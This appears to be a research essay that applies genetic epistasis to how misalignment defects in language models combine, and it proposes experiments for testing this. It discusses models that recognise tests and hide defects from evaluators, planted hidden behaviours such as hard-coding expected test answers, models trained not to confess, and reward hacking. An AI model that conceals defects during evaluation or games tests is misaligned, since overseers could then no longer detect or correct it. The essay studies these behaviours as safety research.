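The closest experiment to training on several kinds of bad data at once taught models two colour preferences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated output, in this case numbers. The teacher had instructions to love two colours. When the two preferences corresponded to opposed directions in the model's internal activity, the student tended to acquire them less evenly than when the directions were similar, and sometimes did not acquire both. Traits can therefore compete during training, but colour preferences are very different from value defects.

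Sycophancy on its own appears to cause little other misalignment. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on sycophantic data raised other measures of misalignment by less than five percentage points. But it also made the models better at recognising tests, and the improvement was significant in three of the four models. A sycophantic model that also had a more dangerous defect might therefore be better at hiding that defect from evaluators. This would be antagonistic epistasis for fitness, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises a release test, even if the two defects together did more harm to users.

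## Evidence from weights and internal representations: do different defects share a mechanism?

Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice seem to misbehave largely through one internal mechanism. Two such defects should therefore reinforce each other while both are weak, but add little to each other once either is strong. Defects that affect separate kinds of input are more likely to have additive effects. Small random changes to a model's weights can show strong synergy, because the model can keep refusing harmful requests after many such changes and then suddenly stop.

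### How two weight changes interact

Let L be a loss that measures how far a model departs from its intended behaviour, θ₀ the base model's weights, and a and b the weight changes behind two defects. For a small change,

L(θ₀ + a) ≈ L(θ₀) + g·a + ½ aᵀHa,

where g is the slope of the loss at the base model and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Expanding the loss for both changes together and subtracting their separate effects gives

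L(θ₀ + a + b) − L(θ₀ + a) − L(θ₀ + b) + L(θ₀) ≈ aᵀHb.

The first-order terms cancel, so the interaction depends on curvature and, for larger changes, on higher-order terms. If we treat −L as log fitness, ε is approximately −aᵀHb, so the interaction is synergistic when aᵀHb is positive and antagonistic when it is negative.

The cross term can be large even if a and b alter completely different weights. Suppose the loss depends on two weights, x and y, as ½(x + y)². If both weights start at 0, raising either one by 1 adds 0.5 to the loss, but raising both adds 2. The two changes are at right angles to each other, but they share a mechanism because both weights feed into the same sum.

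Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derive a similar formula for safety. They treat alignment as a set of separate skills and measure each skill by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. If a model starts out ideal on a skill, a small weight change Δθ lowers its score on that skill by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures curvature. They argue that F is large in only a few directions.

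The number of sensitive directions affects how strongly defects interact. If a skill has only one sensitive direction, every change that harms the skill moves the weights along it. Two changes that each do 1 unit of damage do 4 units together if they push the same way along it, and none if they push opposite ways. With many sensitive directions, two such changes can have a cross term near zero and do about 2 units together. Changes that damage different skills need not interact at all.

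Behaviour may not follow the loss in a straight line. Suppose that a model never misbehaves while its loss is 1 or less, that its rate of bad answers then rises by 20 percentage points per unit of loss, and that the rate levels off at 40%. As before, we can treat the chance of an acceptable answer as fitness:

| Loss from each defect | Cross term | Loss from both | Bad answers, each alone | Bad answers, both | ε in behaviour |
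|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 20% | −0.22 |
| 1 | +2 | 4 | 0% | 40% | −0.51 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 40% | +0.51 |

The losses add in both the first and last rows. In the first row, the threshold makes the defects synergistic in behaviour. In the last row, each defect alone already causes the maximum rate of bad answers, so the pair looks antagonistic. A shared mechanism therefore isn't enough to determine the sign of epistasis, and we also need to know how strong the defects are.

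### One direction in many misaligned models

In *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They fine-tuned one base model on several kinds of bad data and calculated how each fine-tune shifted the average activations. Nadaf reports that the shifts had cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) in all but four layers. Removing this shared direction from one model's activations at every layer cut its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

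Nadaf looked for such a mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the author as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the author as careful. The answer's wording was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the author. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the overlap of random directions.

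That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions barely overlap in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Directions for writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more across the four fields (0.801). Any contrast that means much the same in every field will have a high overlap.

The effects of fine-tuning are stronger evidence. Nadaf examined three published models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The shifts scored 0.90 on a measure of shared direction, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Training on bad financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and training on bad medical advice had a smaller effect of the same kind on answers to financial questions.

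Nadaf then tested whether the directions cause misalignment by removing them from three layers throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero across 2,100 answers, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model also failed to learn the bad financial advice. The removal may have stopped the model from representing any bad character, a much broader effect than removing one defect. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model reduced its misalignment by only 36%, so a defect that has already formed may have other ways of affecting behaviour.

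In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the main direction to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. The dose is a fraction of the activations' typical size:

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

This curve predicts strong synergy between weak defects that share the direction. If two defects each shift the activations by 0.15, either one alone causes almost no misalignment, but together they cause 45.4%, so

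ε = ln 0.546 − 2 ln 0.997 ≈ −0.60.

That is about twice the synergy of the most synergistic *E. coli* pair in Elena and Lenski's experiment. The calculation assumes that shifts from fine-tuning add up the way injected ones do, which nobody has tested.

Stronger defects could misleadingly appear antagonistic because they make the model's answers incoherent. At a dose of 0.50, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 5.4% because only about 5% of answers were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned. Two shifts of 0.25 would therefore give an ε of about +0.39 if the test counted only coherent misaligned answers as failures, even though the model had become worse.

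These results support the simpler explanation for Zhou and Rodolà's merges, that their medical and financial adapters carry largely the same defect. They are also consistent with the dilution curve for a single adapter, in which misalignment almost disappeared at half dose.

### Do the models use the same parts?

Two models could share a direction in their activations but produce it with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment.

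Of the 368 heads they ranked, three were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the models would almost never have even one top-five head in common. To find out whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
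|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. On average, the swapped-in outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for prewritten bad answers. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable between models.

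The experiment used only nine questions, and the medical model had written all the answers that Haseeb and Tahir used to find the heads. The medical model also kept more than half its misalignment, so much of its defect must lie outside those heads.

If a few attention heads produce much of a defect, a merge that takes each head whole from one parent or the other might separate the defect from the rest of the model. But if both parents have the defect in the same heads, there is no unaffected version of those heads to use in the merge.

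Models that merge well may tend to share mechanisms. Song and Zheng describe a finding by Lubana and colleagues that two models rely on similar mechanisms if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. The average of the two models lies on this line. The finding concerns only the task the loss measures, so two models can share general skills and still have different defects.

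### Evidence for independent changes

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task arithmetic, found that adding two task vectors to a model preserves nearly all of the skill each provides separately. They suggested this works because the vectors are nearly at right angles. Nadaf cautions that the team never tested whether additivity depends on right angles, and that their measurements came from image classifiers.

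The angle between two weight changes does not reliably show whether they share a mechanism. Soligo and colleagues found that the misaligned direction in the activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the weight update that produced it. When Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along the reckless-author directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction, even though removing the same directions from the activations had prevented misalignment entirely. Weight changes can evidently affect the shared mechanism indirectly, so two changes at right angles to each other could still strengthen the same tendency.

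Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, offer a better condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Let f be the model's output for an input x, and let τₜ be the task vector for task t, added at dose αₜ. The model is disentangled for a set of tasks if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ),

where each gₜ is zero for inputs outside task t, and g₀, the base model's contribution, is zero for inputs inside any of the tasks. Each task vector then changes the model's answers only on its own inputs. The effect need not be proportional to the dose, so task vectors can add up in a model that is far from linear.

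Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this in CLIP, a model that links images with text. They measured how often adding a second task vector changed the model's predictions on the first task. Such changes were rare at small doses and became more common when both doses exceeded 1. Networks with random weights did not show this separation between tasks, so pretraining must create it.

Backdoors with different triggers come close to meeting the condition, because each affects only the inputs that contain its trigger. If two defects each spoil a different 10% of a test's questions, together they spoil 20%, compared with the multiplicative prediction of 19%, so ε is only about −0.01. A pass/fail release test could still make such defects synergistic in fitness.

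Broad misalignment does not meet the condition, because medical and financial adapters both change the model's answers to the same general questions. Their narrow harms might still be additive, since one adapter affects medical questions and the other financial ones. The same pair could therefore be additive on one test and strongly synergistic on another.

Recent work treats disentanglement as something developers have to impose. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) notes that overlapping task vectors often conflict when added, and proposes a training penalty that confines each vector's influence to its own task. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) pursues the same goal. Ordinary fine-tuning, which produces most public models, has no such penalty.

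Changes that start out independent may not stay independent. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a harmless task can begin at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, then bend towards them because the task's loss is curved. Under their assumptions, early in training, movement along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, a rate at which doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

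*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also shows that avoiding conflict at the start is not enough. Attacks never succeeded against the model before fine-tuning. They succeeded 83.0% of the time after fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless examples, and 54.2% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Safety defects can therefore arise even when developers use clean data, which would raise U, the rate of new defects.

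### The safety basin

Geneticists often let random mutations accumulate and measure how fitness falls. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on four open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They shifted each model's weights by increasing distances in random directions and gave each altered version 80 harmful requests. The models stayed as safe as the originals up to a certain distance, then suddenly lost almost all their safety. But their general ability declined gradually from the start. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin.

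The basin implies strong synergy between random changes. Suppose each change moves the weights by a distance of 1 and safety collapses beyond a distance of 10. Random changes in billions of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so n of them move the weights by about √n. A model could accumulate 100 such changes without becoming less safe, and then lose its safety after a few more. This is close to the threshold in Kondrashov's truncation model. If all the changes pointed the same way, the model would reach the edge of the basin after ten.

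Testing pairs would miss this synergy because any two of the hundred changes would look harmless both separately and together, so ε would be zero. Peck and colleagues described the same problem in organisms.

The merging method also matters near the edge of the basin. If two models have each accumulated 100 different random changes, putting both at a distance of 10, averaging them gives a model at a distance of about 7, safely inside the basin, while adding all the changes at full strength gives one at about 14, well outside it.

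Fine-tuning can take a model out of the basin much sooner than random changes to its weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found a wide basin for Qwen2.5-7B in random directions. In the most damaging direction they found, even a short move destroyed all the abilities they tested. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions fell between these extremes. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the model in a direction along which its safety collapsed quickly, while its other abilities survived. A deliberately trained defect is therefore a poor match for a random mutation.

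Chen and colleagues also found that the basin depends on how they measured performance. It appeared when they scored each answer as a pass or a fail, but the probabilities the model assigned to answers changed smoothly. Similarly, in the example above, a smooth loss produced a threshold in behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that the scoring does not explain the whole effect, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the final answers stayed correct.

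The two studies disagree about general ability. Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics and coding as well as for safety, and the basins were wider in larger models. Peng and colleagues found that ability declines gradually. If Peng and colleagues are right, ordinary performance tests would detect accumulated random damage before safety tests did, and selection for performance would purge some of that damage as a side effect.

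Safety may vary somewhat even inside the basin. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or storing them at lower precision, consistently made attacks more successful. If so, small changes have some effect of their own, and selection could act on them before safety collapses.

The basin concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that leaves it has lost a safeguard rather than acquired a new harmful tendency. The strong synergy that the basin implies therefore applies best to defects that slowly weaken safeguards, such as the side effects of repeated harmless fine-tuning.

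### How typical is emergent misalignment?

Almost all the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from models trained to give bad advice. These models perform the same task in different fields, so some overlap is expected. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the effect of task from that of field and finds that misalignment transfers more evenly between fields than between tasks. For example, when tested as tutors, models trained to be bad tutors misbehaved much more than models trained to give bad critiques. Defects learned from different tasks should therefore share less of their mechanism than defects learned from bad medical and bad financial advice.

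The shared mechanism may also depend on the model and the training method. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned. Nadaf also notes that Drake and Eberstadt activated the misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model when they trained an adapter on insecure code, but not when they trained all the weights. Two developers who train on the same bad data could therefore create defects that interact differently.

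A defect's relation to this mechanism can depend on its training data. In an experiment that Nadaf summarises, researchers trained models on harmless examples of reward hacking. Varied written tasks produced broad misalignment, but coding tasks alone produced reward hacking with almost no broad effect. Reward hacking learned from varied tasks might therefore reinforce a defect caused by bad advice, while reward hacking learned from code would be more likely to add to it independently.

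Other undesirable traits may be partly connected too. Nadaf notes that when Runjin Chen and colleagues studied directions for several character traits, the negative traits tended to change together. They could share a mechanism, or the same training data could encourage all of them. Only a shared mechanism would create a cross term between two defects that developers had trained separately.

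## How to test whether value defects add up, reinforce or mask one another

To test whether two value defects interact, researchers need to compare a model with neither defect, two models with one defect each, and a model with both at full strength. A few hundred answers from each model could reveal a strong interaction, although researchers would have to train each defect several times. Testing Kondrashov's hypothesis takes more work, because it concerns how defects affect a model's number of descendants over many rounds of merging and selection. A survey of public models would be easier, but shared ancestry could hide or mimic the effect.

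### The choice of scale

Suppose that a base model gives bad answers 1% of the time, that defect A or defect B alone raises the rate to 3%, and that both together raise it to 5%. Each defect adds two percentage points, so the rates are additive. The same four numbers look different on other scales:

| Scale | Base | A or B alone | Both, predicted | Both, measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
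| Rate of bad answers | 1% | 3% | 5% | 5% | Additive |
| Log-odds of a bad answer | 1% | 3% | 8.7% | 5% | Antagonistic |
| Log fitness (chance of passing a release test) | 99.9% | 91.9% | 84.5% | 61.6% | Synergistic |

Statisticians often measure yes-or-no outcomes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. Each defect roughly triples the odds of a bad answer, so the pair should multiply the odds by about nine. The last row uses the earlier release test, which allows at most five bad answers in 100, and on that scale ε is about −0.32.

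*The context-dependence of mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2015) argues that researchers must define independence before they measure departures from it. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) compared three predictions with the growth of yeast double mutants. Among pairs whose fitter single mutant had a fitness of 72%, the typical double mutant was within one percentage point of the product of the two single fitnesses. It grew 9.8 points faster than predicted by subtracting both mutations' fitness losses, and 16.8 points slower than if only the worse mutation mattered. The typical pair would therefore have looked antagonistic under the subtraction prediction and synergistic under the worse-mutation prediction.

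Researchers could calibrate a scale for AI models in the same way, by combining many unrelated fine-tunes and finding the scale on which most pairs do not interact. This scale would help them discover which defects share a mechanism. Tests of Kondrashov's hypothesis would still use log fitness, because the theory is defined on that scale.

### Measuring fitness as well as harm

To test the hypothesis, researchers need both a harm score and a measure of how a model's defects change its chance of being released, copied or chosen as a parent. They could give developers a set of models whose defects are known only to the researchers, and record which models the developers choose to build on. A company could use its own records of which candidates it released and which it used to make later models.

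Researchers can count each model's descendants on a public platform, but most counts may be zero. Laufer and colleagues mapped one family that began with an IBM language model, which had 18 children, and only two of those had children of their own. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers would have to average the descendant counts over all models with the same defects before taking the logarithm.

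These records would also show whether a defect such as sycophancy raises fitness instead of lowering it.

### An experiment with two defects

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) already provides suitable defects. Each of its adapters gives Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, and there are versions for the smaller Qwen 3 14B. One behaviour is cheating on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. These two would make a good main pair because their mechanisms probably have little in common. Flattering users and agreeing with users who are wrong probably overlap, so they would make a useful comparison pair.

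Adding two adapters changes the weights more than adding one, and the extra change might damage the model in ways unrelated to either defect. Each defective adapter therefore needs a benign twin of the same size, trained in the same way on harmless data. The four models in the basic experiment would be:

- both benign twins
- defect A with B's benign twin
- defect B with A's benign twin
- defects A and B

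The twins also control for the ordinary conversations used to train these adapters. In one of their two training methods, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each adapter on 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, so adding two adapters adds the effect of the ordinary conversations twice. If the twins are trained on ordinary conversations, every model in the experiment has that effect twice. Researchers should also test the unmodified base model, in case a twin corrects a defect, as the retrieval adapter did in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment.

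Every adapter should be applied at full strength, as it would be in a descendant that inherits it whole. Some evidence suggests this is practical. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second adapter to stop each model confessing its hidden behaviour, added it to the first at full strength, and found that the hidden behaviour remained. However, they trained the second adapter with the first already in place, so two adapters trained separately might not combine as well.

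Two more models would show whether A and B are really the same defect. One has both defects at half dose. The other has A together with A′, an adapter from a second training run on A's data. Suppose that either defect causes bad answers 10% of the time at full dose and 0.5% at half dose, and that the model with both twins gives none:

| Hypothesis | A and B at full dose | A and B at half dose |
|---|---|---|
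| Separate defects, additive on the log scale | 19% | About 1% |
| Separate defects, synergistic | Above 19% | About 1%, or more if they interact at low doses |
| Separate defects, antagonistic | Below 19% | About 1% or less |
| One shared defect | The same as A with A′ | About 10% |

The half-dose model separates the two explanations for Zhou and Rodolà's result most clearly when the defects do not interact at low doses. If they do interact, researchers can compare the pair A and B with the pair A and A′.

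A single overall score could miss some interactions, so the test should report separate results for questions that draw out A, questions that draw out B and general questions. For example, if B makes the model cheat more often on coding problems, the increase would show up in the coding results even if the overall rate hardly changed.

### How many answers, questions and training runs

Suppose that the true rates of bad answers are 0% with neither defect, 10% with either one and 30% with both. Adding the rates predicts 20%, so the interaction to detect is

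I = 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.10.

With n independent answers from each model, the variance of the estimate is the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four models, which is 0.39/n. For an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% significance level, I must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

n = 2.8² × 0.39 / 0.10² ≈ 306.

If fitness is the chance of an acceptable answer, the predicted rate for the pair on the log scale is 19% and ε is about −0.15. Detecting that interaction takes about 240 answers per model. Weaker interactions take far more, about 1,600 for an ε of −0.05 with the same single-defect rates.

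These figures assume that the answers are independent, but several answers to one question tend to resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction, the design effect, which multiplies the required number of answers by

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 306 answers to about 860, spread over 86 questions.

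Collecting more answers cannot make up for having too few questions. With eight questions and the same correlation, an unlimited number of answers gives no more information than 8/0.2 = 40 independent ones. Zhou and Rodolà used eight general questions and 480 answers per setting for their merges of two misaligned adapters. That was enough to detect their very large effect, but a test of epistasis would need a broader set of questions. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 independent groups for reliable error estimates. With 11 to 20 groups, it puts the false-positive rate at 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%.

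The correction can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage in a reading test made the standard errors about three times as large. Miller also recommends comparing models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. In the two-defect experiment, researchers would calculate I for each question and then find the standard error across questions. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the models' sampling temperature, which makes their answers less random, because this changes the behaviour under study.

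The number of training runs matters as much as the number of questions. A thousand answers from one trained model measure that model precisely, but provide little evidence about what another run on the same data would produce. Changing only the random seed had a large effect on Khan and colleagues' merges. If the interaction, I, varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting an average interaction of 10 points would take about ten independently trained pairs, however many answers each model gave.

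### Eight defects at once

Testing defects only in pairs would miss a threshold like the edge of the safety basin, so researchers also need to test larger combinations. Eight defects allow 256 combinations, so testing a random sample is more practical than testing them all.

Hitit and colleagues provide a template for choosing which combinations to test. From 12 public fine-tunes of each base model, they drew 15 random subsets of each even size from two to ten, plus the full set of 12. They used the same subsets for every merging method, so differences between methods could not come from the choice of models. For eight defects, researchers could test 106 models: the clean model, all eight single defects, all 28 pairs, 15 random sets of each size from three to six, all eight sets of seven, and the full set. A benign twin would replace each absent defect, so every model would have eight adapters.

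The simplest analysis fits log fitness to the number of defects n:

ln W = ln W₀ − αn − ½βn².

A positive β means synergy, a negative β means antagonism, and a β of zero means the defects combine additively. Le Rouzic (2014) points out in *Estimating directional epistasis* that this curve treats every defect as equally harmful and can imply that extra ones eventually become beneficial. With α = 0.1 and β = −0.02, for example, fitness starts to rise after the fifth defect. A few extreme cases can also have too much influence on the estimate. Le Rouzic fitted a similar curve to the body weights of crossbred chickens, and removing the birds with the most extreme combinations of genes lowered the estimated strength of epistasis.

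Researchers can avoid the first weakness by giving each defect its own effect and adding one term for the average interaction between pairs. They could instead estimate all 28 pairwise interactions separately, but each estimate would be much less precise. In the chicken data, Le Rouzic estimated 24 separate interactions from about 800 birds, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. A model with one common interaction strength showed clear epistasis and explained 7.8% of the variation in weight, compared with 5.4% for a model without epistasis. Researchers who test every pair should correct for the number of comparisons, since 28 tests at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false positives on average. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that makes this correction and handles grouped questions.

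The interaction between two defects might also depend on which others are present. Poelwijk and colleagues recommend averaging each interaction over many genetic backgrounds to understand a whole system. For A and B, that means measuring their interaction in models with and without each of the other six defects, then averaging the results. This average is more relevant to merging than the result in a clean model, because the parents in a real family may already have several defects.

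A curved scale can create apparent interactions among three or more defects. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, re-examined seven biological data sets in which earlier work had found such interactions among mutations. In five of them, effects did not add on the original scale. After correcting the scale, they still found significant interactions in all seven, so changing the scale does not always remove the need for a model with interaction terms.

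Researchers could use the same adapters to run a cross like those done in organisms, between a heavily flawed parent and a clean one. If the flawed parent has all eight defects and each child inherits each adapter whole with probability one half, the children have four defects on average. With α = β = 0.05, the flawed parent's log fitness is 2.0 below the clean parent's, so the midpoint between the parents is 1.0 below. The children's average is only 0.65 below, as expected under synergy. Researchers should not average the parents' weights in this test, because the result would then depend on how much averaging dilutes each defect.

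### A trial over many generations

Even clear evidence that defects reinforce one another's effects on fitness would not prove that merging helps purge them. To test that, researchers would have to maintain populations of models for many rounds, expose them to the same new defects and tests, and vary only how they reproduce. In the first group, each child would copy a single parent. In the second, it would average the weights of two parents, and in the third, it would inherit whole blocks, each chosen at random from one parent or the other.

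Using adapters would reduce the amount of training, because researchers would train only 40 of them, once. Each model would be a small base model with 20 slots, each holding either a defective adapter or its benign twin, at a strength low enough that 20 adapters do not damage general ability. In every round, researchers would replace an average of one benign twin per model with its defective version, test the models and choose parents. This sets U, the rate of new defects, at roughly 1 while most slots still hold benign twins. A realistic rate might be much lower, but researchers could then easily miss the benefit in a small trial.

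The trial also needs three ways of choosing parents, to separate the possible causes of any benefit:

| How parents are chosen | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Only models below a fixed number of defects reproduce | Tests for a benefit under strong synergy |
| Each defect lowers the chance of reproducing by the same proportion | Measures the benefit of shuffling in a small population without synergy |
| At random | Measures dilution, since any fall in harm happens without selection |

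If block shuffling beats copying only in the threshold condition, the result supports Kondrashov's mechanism. If its advantage is just as large when each defect lowers fitness by the same proportion, the benefit comes from the population's small size, as in Muller's ratchet. The averaging group would show how much the loss of variation weakens selection.

Researchers must test the same number of models per round in each group, because testing more models improves the chance of finding a good one. They should also measure final harm on questions that were not used for selection. Otherwise some models will look good only because they happened to do well on the selection questions.

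Models in one population share ancestors, so the independent unit in this trial is the population. Running ten populations of 50 models for 20 rounds under each of the nine combinations would involve 90,000 models, and asking each model 100 questions would produce nine million answers. A much smaller trial of copying and block shuffling under the threshold alone could provide the first results.

### Surveying public models

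Researchers could also test many public models for a list of defects, count the defects in each, and calculate the variance ratio that Sohail and colleagues used on genomes. A ratio below 1 suggests that the defects reinforce one another.

The survey would have to be large. If it covers eight defects, each present in 10% of models, the expected variance is 8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72. Researchers would then need roughly 4,200 unrelated models for an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 0.93, as in most of Sohail and colleagues' samples.

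Public models are closely related, however, and this alone could produce a misleading result. Suppose there are two families of equal size, and each defect occurs in 5% of the models in one and 15% in the other, with defects occurring independently of one another within each family. Overall, each defect still occurs in 10% of models, but the variance of the count is 0.86 and the ratio is 1.19. Combining the families would make the defects look antagonistic, and the error is more than twice the size of the effect the survey was meant to find.

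Comparing models within one family removes this difference, but independence is still a poor baseline. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are rare on Hugging Face, so defects that arose together in one ancestor can stay together in all its descendants.

Copied training data would have a similar effect, because models from different families that are trained on the same flawed data set may acquire the same group of defects. Researchers could try to correct for this using what developers report, but the records are incomplete. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card, the page that documents a model. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording typical of automatic generation.

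Selective publication can push the ratio in either direction. If developers release only models with at most one known defect, defects will rarely occur together among public models. This real selection results from the release rule and does not show that the defects reinforce one another's harm. People who deliberately publish models without safeguards would have the opposite effect, by adding models with many defects.

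Models published for research could distort a survey even more. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. If a survey counted only the planted behaviours, each of these models would have exactly one. The variance in the number per model would be zero, compared with 0.93 if the behaviours occurred independently. This would look like extreme synergy, even though selection played no part in it.

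A company's private records would make a better survey. If the company tested every candidate and recorded which ones it kept, researchers could compare the defect counts before and after selection. Ancestry and copied data would already affect the candidates before selection, so a change in the associations between defects after selection would be stronger evidence about fitness. Better still, researchers could directly estimate the chance that a model is kept if it has no defects, one defect or several.

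### False synergy and false antagonism

The way a judge scores answers can create an apparent interaction in any of these studies. Suppose that a judge rates alignment from 0 to 100 and that a clean model averages 90. Each defect lowers the average by 30 points, so a model with both averages 30, and individual answers vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 15. The effects on the score are perfectly additive, but the rates of misaligned answers depend on the threshold:

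| An answer is misaligned if it scores below | Neither defect | One defect | Both | Apparent result in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 2% | 50% | Synergistic |
| 60 | 2% | 50% | 98% | Additive |
| 75 | 16% | 84% | 100% | Antagonistic |

*Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* describes the same problem in biology, where a curved relationship between an additive trait and fitness produces apparent epistasis. Researchers should therefore publish the judge's raw scores and repeat the analysis at several thresholds. Zhou and Rodolà did this for their comparison of narrow harm and broad misalignment. As they moved the alignment threshold from 20 to 50, the number of significant results stayed between 19 and 22 out of 28, and none changed direction. But if a threshold determines which models reproduce, any synergy it creates is real, because the threshold is part of fitness.

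Hidden defects distort the measured interaction in ways that changing the threshold cannot fix. Suppose defect A causes bad answers 20% of the time in ordinary use, but the model hides it during tests. Defect B causes bad answers 10% of the time and also stops the model from hiding A. If the defects do not interact in ordinary use, together they cause bad answers 28% of the time. Tests would show 0% for A, 10% for B and 28% for both, which gives an ε of −0.22 and looks like synergy. If B instead made the model better at hiding defects, the two would look antagonistic.

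Asking a model about its defects is unreliable. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models rarely admitted their behaviours, though some still flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary answers. An automated investigator with normal chat access identified the planted behaviour in only 35.5% of attempts. If researchers found only that share of defects and missed the rest at random, a true 7% shortfall in variance would appear as about 2.5%, and they would need roughly eight times as many models to detect it.

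The search method also affects which defects a survey finds. With chat access alone, the investigator identified excessive agreement with users in 17 of 64 attempts and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60. When it could also read a set of automatically generated test conversations, it identified the first in 41 attempts and the second in 37. Researchers should therefore use the same methods on every model, and first measure how often those methods detect defects they have planted, both singly and together.

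Researchers can study test recognition by treating it as one of the two defects in the basic experiment. They would train one adapter to recognise tests and behave well in them, and another to give harmful advice. They would then use two sets of questions, one that looks like a release test and one that looks like ordinary use. If the pair is antagonistic on the first set and additive on the second, recognising the test protects the harmful adapter from selection without reducing the harm to users.
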